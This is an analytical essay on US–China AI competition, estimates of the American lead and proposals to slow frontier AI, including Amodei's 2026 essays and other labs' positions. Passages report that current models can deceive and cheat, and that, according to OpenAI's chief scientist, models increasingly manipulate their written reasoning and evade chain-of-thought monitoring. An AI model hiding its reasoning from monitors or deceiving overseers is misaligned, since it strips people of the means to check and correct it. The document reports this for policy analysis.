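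Smuggling past American rules is some evidence that Chinese companies would evade a treaty, but it isn't evidence that a secret frontier project exists, and Anthropic does not allege one in its paper. In arguing for export controls, Amodei says that a billion dollars of activity can be hidden, but $10 billion is hard to hide and $100 billion harder, and that a million chips may be physically difficult to smuggle. If so, a secret programme large enough to overtake the Americans would also be hard to conceal. The main difference is that enforcing a treaty would require detecting chips made and used in China, which don't have to be smuggled across a border.

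Finally, Chinese officials might learn something useful from what the Americans disclose in talks. This risk is plausible when the Americans share tests of dangerous abilities, since the results show what American models can do and sometimes how they do it. But the risk is probably small compared with the leaks that ChinaTalk lists, and the British and American testing institutes already publish a good deal. The exchange might even favour the Americans, because if only 3 of China's 13 leading developers publish safety results, American officials have more to learn about Chinese testing than Chinese officials have to learn about American testing.

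### How large is the lead?

The most quoted estimate is that open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) lag closed ones by four months. It comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and covers January to May 2026. For each day in that period, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, or six if the open-weight model had to score strictly higher than the one it was catching.

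This compares open and closed models, so it is only a rough guide to the gap between China and the United States, though Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models. In Epoch AI's direct comparison of the two countries, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Both measures may understate the gap. Epoch warns that open-weight models do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers concentrate on the public ones, and that American companies sometimes don't release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also mentions a possible bias in the other direction, because people who run private tests often use outside hosting companies for Chinese models, and poor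 hosting can make a model look worse than it is.

Estimates from government testers fall in a similar range. In July 2026 the British AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on hacking tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* concludes that they performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI says this result applies only to hacking. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 on a wider range of subjects, including mathematics, natural science and software engineering, and put it about eight months behind.

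That same July, Moonshot, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models in a public ranking of front-end coding (the parts of a program users see). Axios covered the release under the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A joint test by the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), then found K3 significantly below the frontier in cyber capabilities. On the simulated 32-step network attack that Mythos had been the first to complete, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. K3 never achieved the most serious kind of software exploit in 41 attempts, while the best American models did so about 20 times.

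The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the unevenness. A distilled model can learn only from the answers the original model gives, and the public versions of the American models have safeguards against this kind of request. But K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten tries, only about three months after Anthropic announced Mythos.

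The autumn figures don't all agree. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports an estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence, published on 5 October, that the best Chinese models were only 3% behind on the LiveBench benchmark (81.1 against 83.4), down from 15% earlier in the year. A difference in scores can't be converted directly into months, and even a large difference in ability may look small on a test where the best models already do well. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from 16 October that the best open-weight model, the Chinese GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on hacking, and one from September that open-weight models were about seven months behind at reasoning about furniture assembly. By late November, Ahmed was reporting that the lag might grow to as much as nine months as American restrictions on distillation and on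 renting chips abroad took effect.

The best single estimate of the American lead over China in late 2026 is probably six or seven months. Four months is a reasonable pessimistic estimate from the American point of view.

### How long would the lead last?

If American companies slow to a fraction s of their present pace and Chinese companies move at a fraction f of that American pace, the gap shrinks by f − s months of progress every month. A lead of G months therefore lasts G/(f − s) months. A four-month lead would last eight months if the Americans went at half speed (s = 0.5) and the Chinese at full speed (f = 1). It would last 16 months if the Chinese slowed to three-quarters speed (f = 0.75).

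Pacing is meant to gain time. At half speed, the Americans fall half a month behind their old schedule every month, so eight months at that speed gains them four months. More generally, they gain (1 − s)G/(f − s) months before their lead runs out. The table shows the results for an American slowdown to half speed.

| American lead | Chinese pace | Lead gone after | Extra time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
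| 4 months | Full | 8 months | 4 months |
| 4 months | Three-quarters | 16 months | 8 months |
| 7 months | Full | 14 months | 7 months |
| 7 months | Three-quarters | 28 months | 14 months |
| 12 months | Full | 24 months | 12 months |
| 12 months | Three-quarters | 48 months | 24 months |

If the follower keeps going at full pace, the leader loses a month of its lead for every month of extra time it gains, however gently it slows. A lead of four or even seven months is therefore too short to provide the extra year or two that Amodei wants. The 12- to 24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for in 2028 would be just about long enough.

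A company that wants more time than its lead allows has to lengthen the lead or slow China down. Export controls might do both, but an agreement could also slow China. If China agreed to go at three-quarters speed, the time gained would double, and if it slowed as much as the Americans did, they would keep their lead indefinitely. So companies that fear losing their lead also have a reason to seek an agreement with China, provided the Americans can tell whether it is complying.

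ChinaTalk challenges this arithmetic's assumption that China's pace is independent of America's. It estimates that China is six or seven months behind today and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it weren't following the Americans. A slower leader also slows its follower, as in Hyams's argument about distillation. Suppose, for example, that half of China's progress comes from following and that this half slows in proportion to the American pace. If the Americans slowed to half speed, China would slow to three-quarters speed, even without an agreement.

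More generally, if b is the share of China's progress that depends on following, a lead of G months gives G/(1 − b) months of extra time. If b is one half, a seven-month lead gives 14 months, which is within the range Amodei wants. Nobody has measured b. ChinaTalk's estimates suggest only that it is not small, and it may well fall as China gets closer, because there is less left to copy.

On Amodei's illustrative figures, American companies that gave up half their computing power would also lose less ground than one might expect. A tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points to a model's score in his example, so halving the budget would lower the score by only about six points. If the companies really have 16 times as much computing power as China, they would still have eight times as much. ChinaTalk thinks such restrictions would use up some of the lead but probably not all of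 it. It is more optimistic about a rule that made companies hold finished models back for longer testing, because Chinese developers would have to wait for them too. But such a rule would not slow the growth of capabilities inside the companies, so it would do little about a model that escapes control before release.

ChinaTalk concludes that the United States may not need an agreement with China to regulate AI. That seems plausible for a delay of about a year, but not for the much longer halt that Scher and colleagues have in mind. Unless all of China's progress comes from following the United States, China would eventually catch up during a halt.

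All these calculations assume steady progress, an assumption that would fail under recursive self-improvement. Anthropic expects a compute advantage to compound as models do more of the research. If so, the Americans might widen their lead by continuing and would give up more by slowing down.

### Doubts about putting the lead first

People who argue that a larger lead makes pacing safer should be able to say how large it has to be. Zilan Qian, of the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington, "How far ahead is far ahead?", and none of them seemed to have a clear answer. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better", and that the demand to get ahead first could become a permanent argument against regulation. She thinks people keep finding reasons to believe that China is about to catch up, such as its large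 supply of electricity, even though this cannot make up for its lack of advanced chips.

A company that wants a year of extra time and expects China to go at full speed needs a 12-month lead, which partly answers Qian's objection. But her objection is mainly about whether the Americans would slow down once they had that lead. One way to enlarge the lead is to speed up American AI development, including through recursive self-improvement, but that uses up the time that pacing is supposed to gain.

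It is also uncertain whether the US can achieve a lead of that size. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib have argued that DeepSeek shows a lead cannot be kept. Still, every model at the frontier of Epoch's index since 2023 has been American, so the lead has survived DeepSeek. But it has averaged seven months and never exceeded 14. Anthropic's target of 12 to 24 months starts close to that maximum, and reaching it depends on closing loopholes that three successive administrations have left open.

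An American lead protects Americans from what the Chinese government might do with the best models, but not from an American model that nobody can control. Amodei admits in his DeepSeek essay that a unipolar world might not last, but he hopes that recursive self-improvement will turn a temporary lead into a durable one. American safety from China would then come from the same process that now frightens him. Anthropic's later paper says the competition has no finish line, which makes it harder to see when the leader could relax.

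Another objection is that pursuing a lead provokes the danger it is supposed to prevent. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma. One country's defensive measures look to its rival like preparations for attack, so the rival responds in kind and both are less safe. Chinese officials who read Anthropic's preferred scenario would see that it gives the United States an "overwhelming AI advantage" to use as leverage over them. Amodei is unwilling to trust Beijing, but Beijing would have to trust his statement, in a footnote to his earlier essay, that he wants to prevent military dominance by authoritarian governments and not to deny them advances in science and medicine.

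Anthropic would answer that the American government is accountable to voters, while the Chinese government represses its critics. This may justify preferring an American lead, but it doesn't make that lead less alarming to Beijing. A better answer is that China would be racing anyway. Anthropic points out that China began its large state chip programmes years before the United States imposed export controls, so American restraint might not have led China to hold back much. But fear of an American lead could still make China move faster than it otherwise would.

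### Do chip controls help or hinder talks?

In the preferred scenario of Anthropic's paper, America's lead gives Washington the leverage to get Beijing to negotiate and to win its cooperation on AI governance and trade. The opposite view is that no government will negotiate seriously about safety with a rival that is trying to hold back its economy, and Beijing does complain about the controls.

US chip controls evidently do not make all talks with China impossible. The United States introduced its main controls in 2022 and tightened them in October 2023, and about a year later the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. But that agreement required neither side to give up much, and there is no sign so far that the chip shortage has made Beijing more willing to accept a limit on development.

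Export controls also give China a reason to bargain only if it can hope to have them relaxed. Anthropic's recommendations would all tighten them, and in 2025 Amodei wanted to ban even the H20, a weaker chip that American companies could still sell to China. If nothing Beijing offered would get it more chips, the US can't really use the controls to bargain. They might still help bring about a deal by widening the American lead, if China came to see that it could not win and preferred an agreed limit to losing.

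Anthropic hopes for a larger lead by 2028 and expects talks to go best once it has one. But Amodei fears an AI swarm that could arrive within 6 to 12 months of September 2026. If he is right, talks that wait for the larger lead would come too late.

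## What does Anthropic's leadership want from China, and how much does it depend on it?

Dario Amodei published four long essays about AI policy in 2026. His opinion of the Chinese government barely changed between them, but his opinion of talks with China shifted. In January he could not see how anyone would persuade authoritarian countries to slow down. By September he thought slowing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation. Throughout, he wanted to keep advanced chips out of China.

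### January and February: nobody to agree with

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei ranks those who might use AI to seize power by how much they worry him. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first, ahead of democratic governments and AI companies like his own. He argues that China is second only to the United States in AI, and that its autocratic government already runs a high-tech surveillance state. He doubts that nuclear weapons would protect other countries from a government with much better AI, because that AI might find their submarines or attack the satellites that detect a launch. He also thinks whoever takes the lead may keep it, because each generation of AI can help design the next.

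These beliefs leave little room for an agreement. Amodei calls the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argues that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going, because the technology is so valuable and nobody could enforce a promise. "I don't see how we could possibly convince them to stop," he writes. On this view, such governments would race whatever their rivals did, so reassuring them would not help.

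Amodei instead proposes a plan that does not need Beijing's consent. Democracies would deny autocracies chips and chipmaking equipment for a few years, and use the resulting buffer to build AI more carefully. He expects this to let them slow down only slightly. The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found the essay entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements.

Amodei is sceptical about most international cooperation on AI, but he thinks governments might agree to keep AI out of biological weapons, because even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks. He cites the existing treaties against such weapons as a precedent. That precedent is mixed, because the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. But a government that fears terrorists has its own reasons to stop AI models from helping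 them, so it might keep that part of an agreement without inspectors.

The following month Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary rules that match a model's safeguards to its dangers. The company had previously pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The new version took effect on 24 February. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

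That competitor could be American. By November Amodei was writing that only a few months usually separate the leading American companies from one another, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If so, whether Anthropic can pause without falling behind will usually depend on OpenAI or Google rather than DeepSeek. An agreement with China would do little to help Anthropic pause unless the American companies also reached one among themselves.

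In a footnote to his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei makes a general argument for keeping such rules flexible. He says that requirements which turn out to matter very little can take up 95% of the company's compliance work, while some of the biggest risks aren't covered at all. That is a good reason to revise the requirements, but it doesn't explain why a pause should depend on being ahead. To justify that condition, Anthropic has to believe that a company which pauses without a lead gives up its influence without reducing the danger.

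### June: a coalition of democracies

In June, Amodei proposed that democracies respond to China by forming a coalition. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment with one another, deny them to adversaries, and defend each other with AI. They would also coordinate their policies on biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, and they would have to reject AI-powered repression. Amodei hoped that the whole world would eventually join, including countries that have less in common with the founders. But China would have to give up much of its surveillance state to join. Until then, it would have no part in the coalition's work on safety, and the essay proposes no talks with it.

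Amodei illustrates the stakes by comparing a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing the US Marines of the Second World War. Three years is several times the current American lead, so the comparison doesn't show that a gap of months would decide a war.

He also accepts that AI may soon be less like aircraft, which regulators can certify, and more like nuclear materials that threaten humanity. That might call for stricter rules, but in June he did not want to propose them before the evidence supported them.

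Others at Anthropic have also spoken of China mainly as a competitor. In December 2025, Tarun Chhabra, who leads the company's national security policy, gave a Senate committee recommendations for keeping "as large of a lead as possible" in science and manufacturing as well as AI (Chhabra, 2025). In July 2026, the company was calling for tighter export controls, arguing that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through distillation (Seth, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, 2026).

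### September: the three-step plan

When campaigners first asked for a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense. He writes in his September essay that studying the weak models of that time to learn about dangerous ones would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can learn a great deal from them, and extra time is more valuable than it was. Anything that would give researchers more time is presumably more valuable too, including the agreement with China that he had dismissed in January.

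In the first step of Amodei's plan, each AI company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of continuing access that an employee has. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, examine how it trains its models, and report incidents. Similarly, some banks already have government supervisors working on their premises. Amodei committed Anthropic to this step at once, without waiting for anybody else.

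The companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of AI. Competition law is an obstacle because rivals that agree to slow down together resemble a cartel. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* reports that Amodei wants an antitrust waiver for the companies. Since laws take time, he thinks companies should set voluntary standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

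Finally, the democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible". Amodei says that the steps don't have to happen strictly in order and that some may be much harder than others. Beijing therefore can't block the plan by refusing to talk, though doing so could shorten the slowdown.

Amodei sees embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any promise to slow down. If Beijing trusted them, they could also show Chinese officials that American companies were keeping an agreement. Chinese companies would have to accept something equivalent, and Amodei concedes that verifying compliance is a serious challenge. Verification has been difficult in the United States too. thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the American companies have since given evaluators less than full employee-like access, partly because they have intellectual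 property to protect.

### What he would ask of Beijing

Amodei writes in the September essay that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". He also warns of "grave danger" to America and everyone else if China were to take the lead. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) includes both quotations.

Amodei describes four levels of possible agreement, according to The New Indian Express. The lowest is a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, the second highest is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and the highest is a full pause. In an interview before President Xi's visit to Washington that month, he hoped the two presidents could agree on the biological weapons ban. He called a speed limit "the more long-term thing" and expected it to be "very difficult" because of the military incentives to press on. A Plebe's Site's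 *Silly* (2026) quotes the interview to ridicule it.

Amodei thinks the ban is the most achievable item, but like the 2024 agreement on nuclear command, it would not change the pace of AI development. He is much less hopeful about the speed limit and the pause, which would change that pace.

Amodei models the speed limit on the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to freeze the number of their long-range missile launchers. The comparison is apt in that SALT limited an arms race without ending it. However, each country could count the other's launchers by satellite, while nobody can measure self-improvement from outside a data centre, as The New Indian Express objects. Amodei concedes that limits on inputs may be "gameable". SALT had the same problem, because it did not cap the number of warheads on each missile, and both countries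 added more.

The comparison is also weak because Amodei wants both an agreement with China and a large American lead. By 1972 the Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the United States in missiles, so neither country had to accept being behind to sign that year's agreement.

### How a lead and an agreement fit together

NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that the September essay urges democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible". According to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), Amodei asks Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on the remote use of foreign data centres. He also wants Washington to prevent unauthorised distillation.

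The New Indian Express sees an unresolved tension here, because he is asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The two are compatible if the United States uses its lead to slow down before China has agreed to anything. The lead may also help it get further in talks, as Anthropic hopes in its paper on 2028. But slowing down uses up the lead unless China slows down too, so the slowdown needs an agreement to last.

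It is less clear what China would gain. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington will need threats to get a mutual deal. Amodei's combination would offer China a safer world in which it stays behind. How attractive Beijing finds that offer depends largely on how much it fears AI itself.

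The New Indian Express reaches a similar conclusion using a model of a two-player race developed by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The results depend on how far apart the players are, how much the winner gains, how bad losing control would be, and how sure the players are that the prize exists. In one outcome, Subversion, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to overtake it. The columnist places Amodei's essay in this scenario and reports that, in the model, Subversion ends when the laggard comes to see catastrophe as worse, not when its chip supply falls. Yet Amodei's essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

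This is a fair criticism of chip controls as a way to make China want a slowdown. Amodei mostly wants the controls to make a Chinese sprint take longer, which they can do without changing anyone's mind in Beijing. Still, if a lasting slowdown needs China's agreement, evidence that might frighten Chinese officials probably deserves more than a sentence.

A larger lead also creates problems for people outside Anthropic. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told NDTV that Beijing can now retaliate with controls on rare earths, and that the American AI boom relies on many Chinese data-centre components. President Trump has kept export controls on the most advanced chips but has been open to selling China others, such as Nvidia's H200.

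### November: laws that don't wait for China

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wants the US Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and to limit the speed of development. For example, companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build future ones. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, with an exemption for safety work. It has also delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

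Amodei does not make these laws conditional on anything China does. According to thezvi's summary, Amodei answers objections about China by saying that the United States has other ways to restrain it and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. The other ways include the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills on chips and chipmaking equipment.

Amodei's November summary of the September plan describes coordination with China differently. The plan called for democratic governments to attempt coordination with authoritarian ones and take verification seriously. In November, Amodei says the United States should pursue coordination with China "on AI safety while also holding the line on export controls". He now mentions governing the pace of AI only as a task for democratic governments and industry. A one-sentence summary is weak evidence of a change in position, and he may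 not have meant to drop anything. But the new wording would fit a more modest aim for talks, in which the two countries exchange warnings and safety knowledge while only the democracies slow down.

In a footnote, he praises the White House for encouraging further cooperation with China and for setting up an incident hotline in September, which is the least demanding kind of agreement.

Amodei still considers a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. A treaty that bound China could remove the first reason, but not the other two.

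Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe AI could not be built safely. This promise has no condition about holding a lead, so it appears to go further than the February policy. But thezvi sees no explanation of why Amodei thinks he would notice in time.

### How much depends on Beijing

Amodei clearly thinks talks with China are useful, and since September he has come close to saying that a lasting slowdown, at least a global one, requires them. He has not said that survival depends on them, and in November he wrote that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Because Amodei hardly mentions international coordination, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, infers that he expects a domestic slowdown to be enough. Lifland (2026) acknowledges in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that Amodei never says this explicitly.

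Lifland's forecasts give a rough idea of how much time the United States could gain by acting alone. His group estimates that if the 60- to 90-day waiting period began in January 2027 and covered every improvement in the models, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and that of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. With Anthropic's 14-day version applied throughout, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. The six-week training delay gains only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. All these figures are medians of very uncertain forecasts.

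If Chinese developers kept to their old schedule, a five-month delay would shorten the American lead by five months, leaving one month of a six-month lead or seven months of a 12-month lead. The waiting period Amodei wants therefore fits within his own estimate of the lead, though only just at the lower end.

Amodei can therefore do without an agreement with China if a few months are enough for safety research. If the research takes two years, the most he hoped for in September, he needs either China's consent or the much longer lead that Anthropic hopes to have by 2028.

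Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so he concludes that international coordination is likely required. He and Amodei worry about much the same catastrophe, but they disagree about how close researchers are to knowing how to align a superintelligence. That disagreement is enough to lead them to different conclusions, even if they agree about China.

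### Too hostile or too mild?

Some critics think Amodei has made an agreement harder to reach. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci calls it unrealistic to describe China as "authoritarian", a "grave danger" and "militarily existential" and then expect it to negotiate. He would rather start from what both countries stand to lose. He cites a study which found that negative portrayals of an adversary make the public more reluctant to cooperate against common threats, though he admits it did not look at political leaders. Beijing reacted angrily to the September essay, but the two governments still agreed on the hotline that month, so Amodei's language doesn't seem to have prevented talks at that modest level.

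In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also count. He also asks why we should assume the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh all of those. Amodei could reply that an uncontrolled American system and an obedient Chinese one are both worth fearing. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show how large a lead has to be before it is dangerous.

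Hawks have the opposite complaint. A Plebe's Site calls it "national suicide" to depend on China's word about weapons, since nobody outside a well-secured laboratory could see what its researchers were doing.

The critics who find Amodei too mild mostly share his fear of losing control of AI. Lifland wants to reverse Amodei's order of events. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would have the United States resume, but as slowly as it could without losing.

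A pause would be a much more convincing signal than an essay, but the American lead would shrink if the talks dragged on. The first SALT agreement took two and a half years to negotiate, much longer than the present lead would last if China kept going at full speed.

Thezvi is less worried on this point because he thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes, especially if China had to push the frontier forward by itself. His main complaint is about safety. He considers even the best practices that Anthropic is trying to spread through the industry "woefully inadequate", and he finds no argument in the November essay that Anthropic can build powerful AI safely.

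thezvi also wants Amodei to say, as Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten has requested, whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all the relevant parties. thezvi presumes that Amodei would still oppose one. If thezvi is right, China is not Amodei's only reason for opposing a pause, and Beijing's agreement would not be enough to change his mind.

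## What do the leaders and staff of the other AI companies say?

On 11 September 2026, the day before Amodei published his call for pacing, Fortune's editor asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whether a slowdown should extend to the competition between the United States and China. Altman replied that a deal ought to be easy to reach and would win Trump and Xi a shared Nobel Peace Prize. He thought the whole agreement might fit on one page (Ma 2026, *Trump and Xi Jinping would both win the Nobel Peace Prize*).

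### Altman's one-page treaty

Altman's page would contain rules for developing and testing AI and for monitoring alignment, and developers would have to satisfy them "before anyone proceeds". The two countries, or some international body, would watch for violations and prevent "one country running away" with too much power. When the editor asked whether a ban on recursive self-improvement would be enough, Altman said it probably wouldn't.

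Altman's proposal is a verified limit on development, the hardest kind of agreement to reach, though he makes it sound modest. It would limit AI through safety tests instead of a cap on speed or computing power. A government that thinks the danger is small might accept this more easily, because it would expect its own companies to pass. But the two governments would first have to agree on the tests, which would be hard to fit on one page. MIRI's draft treaty needs several thresholds just to limit computation.

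The clause about running away sets Altman apart from Amodei, who wants democracies to keep as large a lead as possible. Altman's treaty would presumably limit either country's lead, including America's. He says each country worries that the other will reach superintelligence first, so he treats Beijing's fear of an American lead as something a treaty should address. China would therefore have more to gain from signing than it would under Amodei's plan. Winning support in Washington would probably be harder, since Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that Trump told the United Nations that month that America was ahead of China "by a lot" and would stay there.

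Altman says "neither of us should be taking loss-of-control risk" to beat the other country. He clearly claims that talks would be useful, and implies that without an agreement the race will push both countries into taking that risk. In the remarks Ma reports, he does not say humanity will die without a treaty.

### How OpenAI's position changed

OpenAI talked about China very differently in March 2025, when it sent the White House its proposals for a national AI plan. It warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and that DeepSeek had shown the American lead was narrow. It wanted relief from state laws, freedom to train on copyrighted material, more data centres, and export rules that would spread American AI abroad. Its main proposals did not include an agreement with Beijing.

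On 13 May 2026, hours before Trump met Xi in Beijing, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the company would support a US-led global AI governance body that included China. He argued that the United States could use its lead to create one, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). Altman proposed something similar in the Financial Times on 1 July. His "US-led international forum" would set standards, analyse risks impartially, and make the technology available to countries and companies that followed the rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

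Both proposals keep the United States in charge. China could join, and would get access to American AI if it complied. By September, Altman was describing oversight by both countries or by an international body. He said this in an interview, where answers are less considered than in an op-ed, and he may still expect the United States to lead. But letting Beijing help run an oversight body would be a much larger concession than letting it join one led by the United States.

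The attack on Hugging Face came in between. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused some of its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 29 July he told reporters at the Capitol that he had talked to White House officials about the "need" to pace AI. He said on a podcast that society might need time to "harden" against new capabilities. If that is the purpose of slowing down, even a short delay helps, because defenders can use it to fix software. If the purpose is to make a superintelligence safe, the delay could have to be much longer, and China's pace would matter more.

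### Pachocki's essay

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September, that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He expects and hopes for voluntary slowdowns until the industry has shared safety standards. He also wants international coordination to become a top priority for governments.

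Pachocki never mentions China. He imagines outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies enforcing the standards, and any agreement that set them worldwide would have to include China. But he doesn't make the first slowdowns depend on such an agreement, and he says OpenAI will hold off on further scaling on its own if it has to. He seems to think that companies can begin slowing down without China, but that governments will have to coordinate for the slowdown to last.

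Pachocki's account of monitoring is a problem for Altman's treaty, which depends on good tests. OpenAI's main method has been to read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. The company avoids training the model on that reasoning, so the model has no direct incentive to hide anything in it. Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which OpenAI does have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it out. If OpenAI's chief scientist is losing confidence in the company's best way of checking its own models, the two governments would have trouble writing a test that either could trust.

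Pachocki also explains why OpenAI keeps going. He thinks the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them for defence against other AI. He says the company directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, although he doubts that greatly accelerating research is right for everyone collectively. He is describing a prisoner's dilemma, but he does not say which rivals he has in mind, and OpenAI would face the same pressure from Anthropic and Google if China had no AI companies.

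### Google, xAI, Microsoft and Meta

In October 2023, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told the Guardian that the world could start with something like the UN's climate panel, which assesses evidence for governments. Later it might need a joint research centre like CERN, the European physics laboratory, and perhaps an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. A country can join such a body without accepting a limit. China, for example, has belonged to the IAEA since 1984 and has still expanded its nuclear arsenal.

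Stephanie Chan, a researcher at Google, wrote in July that Hassabis had publicly supported having the ability to slow down. Martin reports that Google's leadership also supported Amodei's September call. This doesn't show that Google shares Amodei's views on chips or on the terms of an agreement, since people who agree that the industry should slow down can still disagree about how to treat China.

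Martin also lists Elon Musk of xAI among those calling for a slowdown that weekend, but attributes no remark about China to him. Martin's account does not include Microsoft or Meta among the companies that agreed, so it is not evidence that Satya Nadella or Mark Zuckerberg endorsed Amodei's call.

### Huang's case for talking

Jensen Huang of Nvidia wants more contact with China but does not ask for a slowdown. In April he said that coordination between the US and China was "glaringly missing because of our current attitude about China as an adversary", CBS News reports. He also opposed export controls on chips to China and called them a failure in May 2025.

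These positions are consistent if hostility is the main obstacle to safety. Researchers who talk to each other can share evidence of danger, which might eventually persuade a government that underestimates it. But if the main problem is that China would continue while the Americans slowed down, selling China more chips would make the problem worse. Huang's position also benefits Nvidia, which would sell those chips.

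In September, Trump phoned Huang, who was on stage at an event and put the call on speaker. Trump told the audience, "Whatever Dario said this weekend won't stop our progress," according to *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026).

### The employees' letter

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They ask the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" needed to pace "the frontier of automated AI development". They want a way to slow AI research that AI systems largely do themselves. thezvi, who reprints the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they are asking the government to prepare for a slowdown, which leaves open whether it should begin one.

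The letter doesn't mention China, but it refers to the intense competitive pressure that discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. An international effort to control the pace of frontier AI development would accomplish little without the country in second place, so the signatories' request implies some cooperation with China. They don't say when that cooperation should start or what the United States should offer.

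akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list from the first evening, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Of all the signatories, 533 work at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The total reached 1,224 by the next day, and the programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324. thezvi noted that xAI was conspicuously missing.

The signatories are a small minority of their companies' employees. An estimate quoted by thezvi, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, puts them at about 10% of staff at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% of Google's AI staff. But many are senior, including Amodei, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief research officer Mark Chen and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Other signatories include Hubinger and Coxon, who signed six weeks before resigning from Anthropic.

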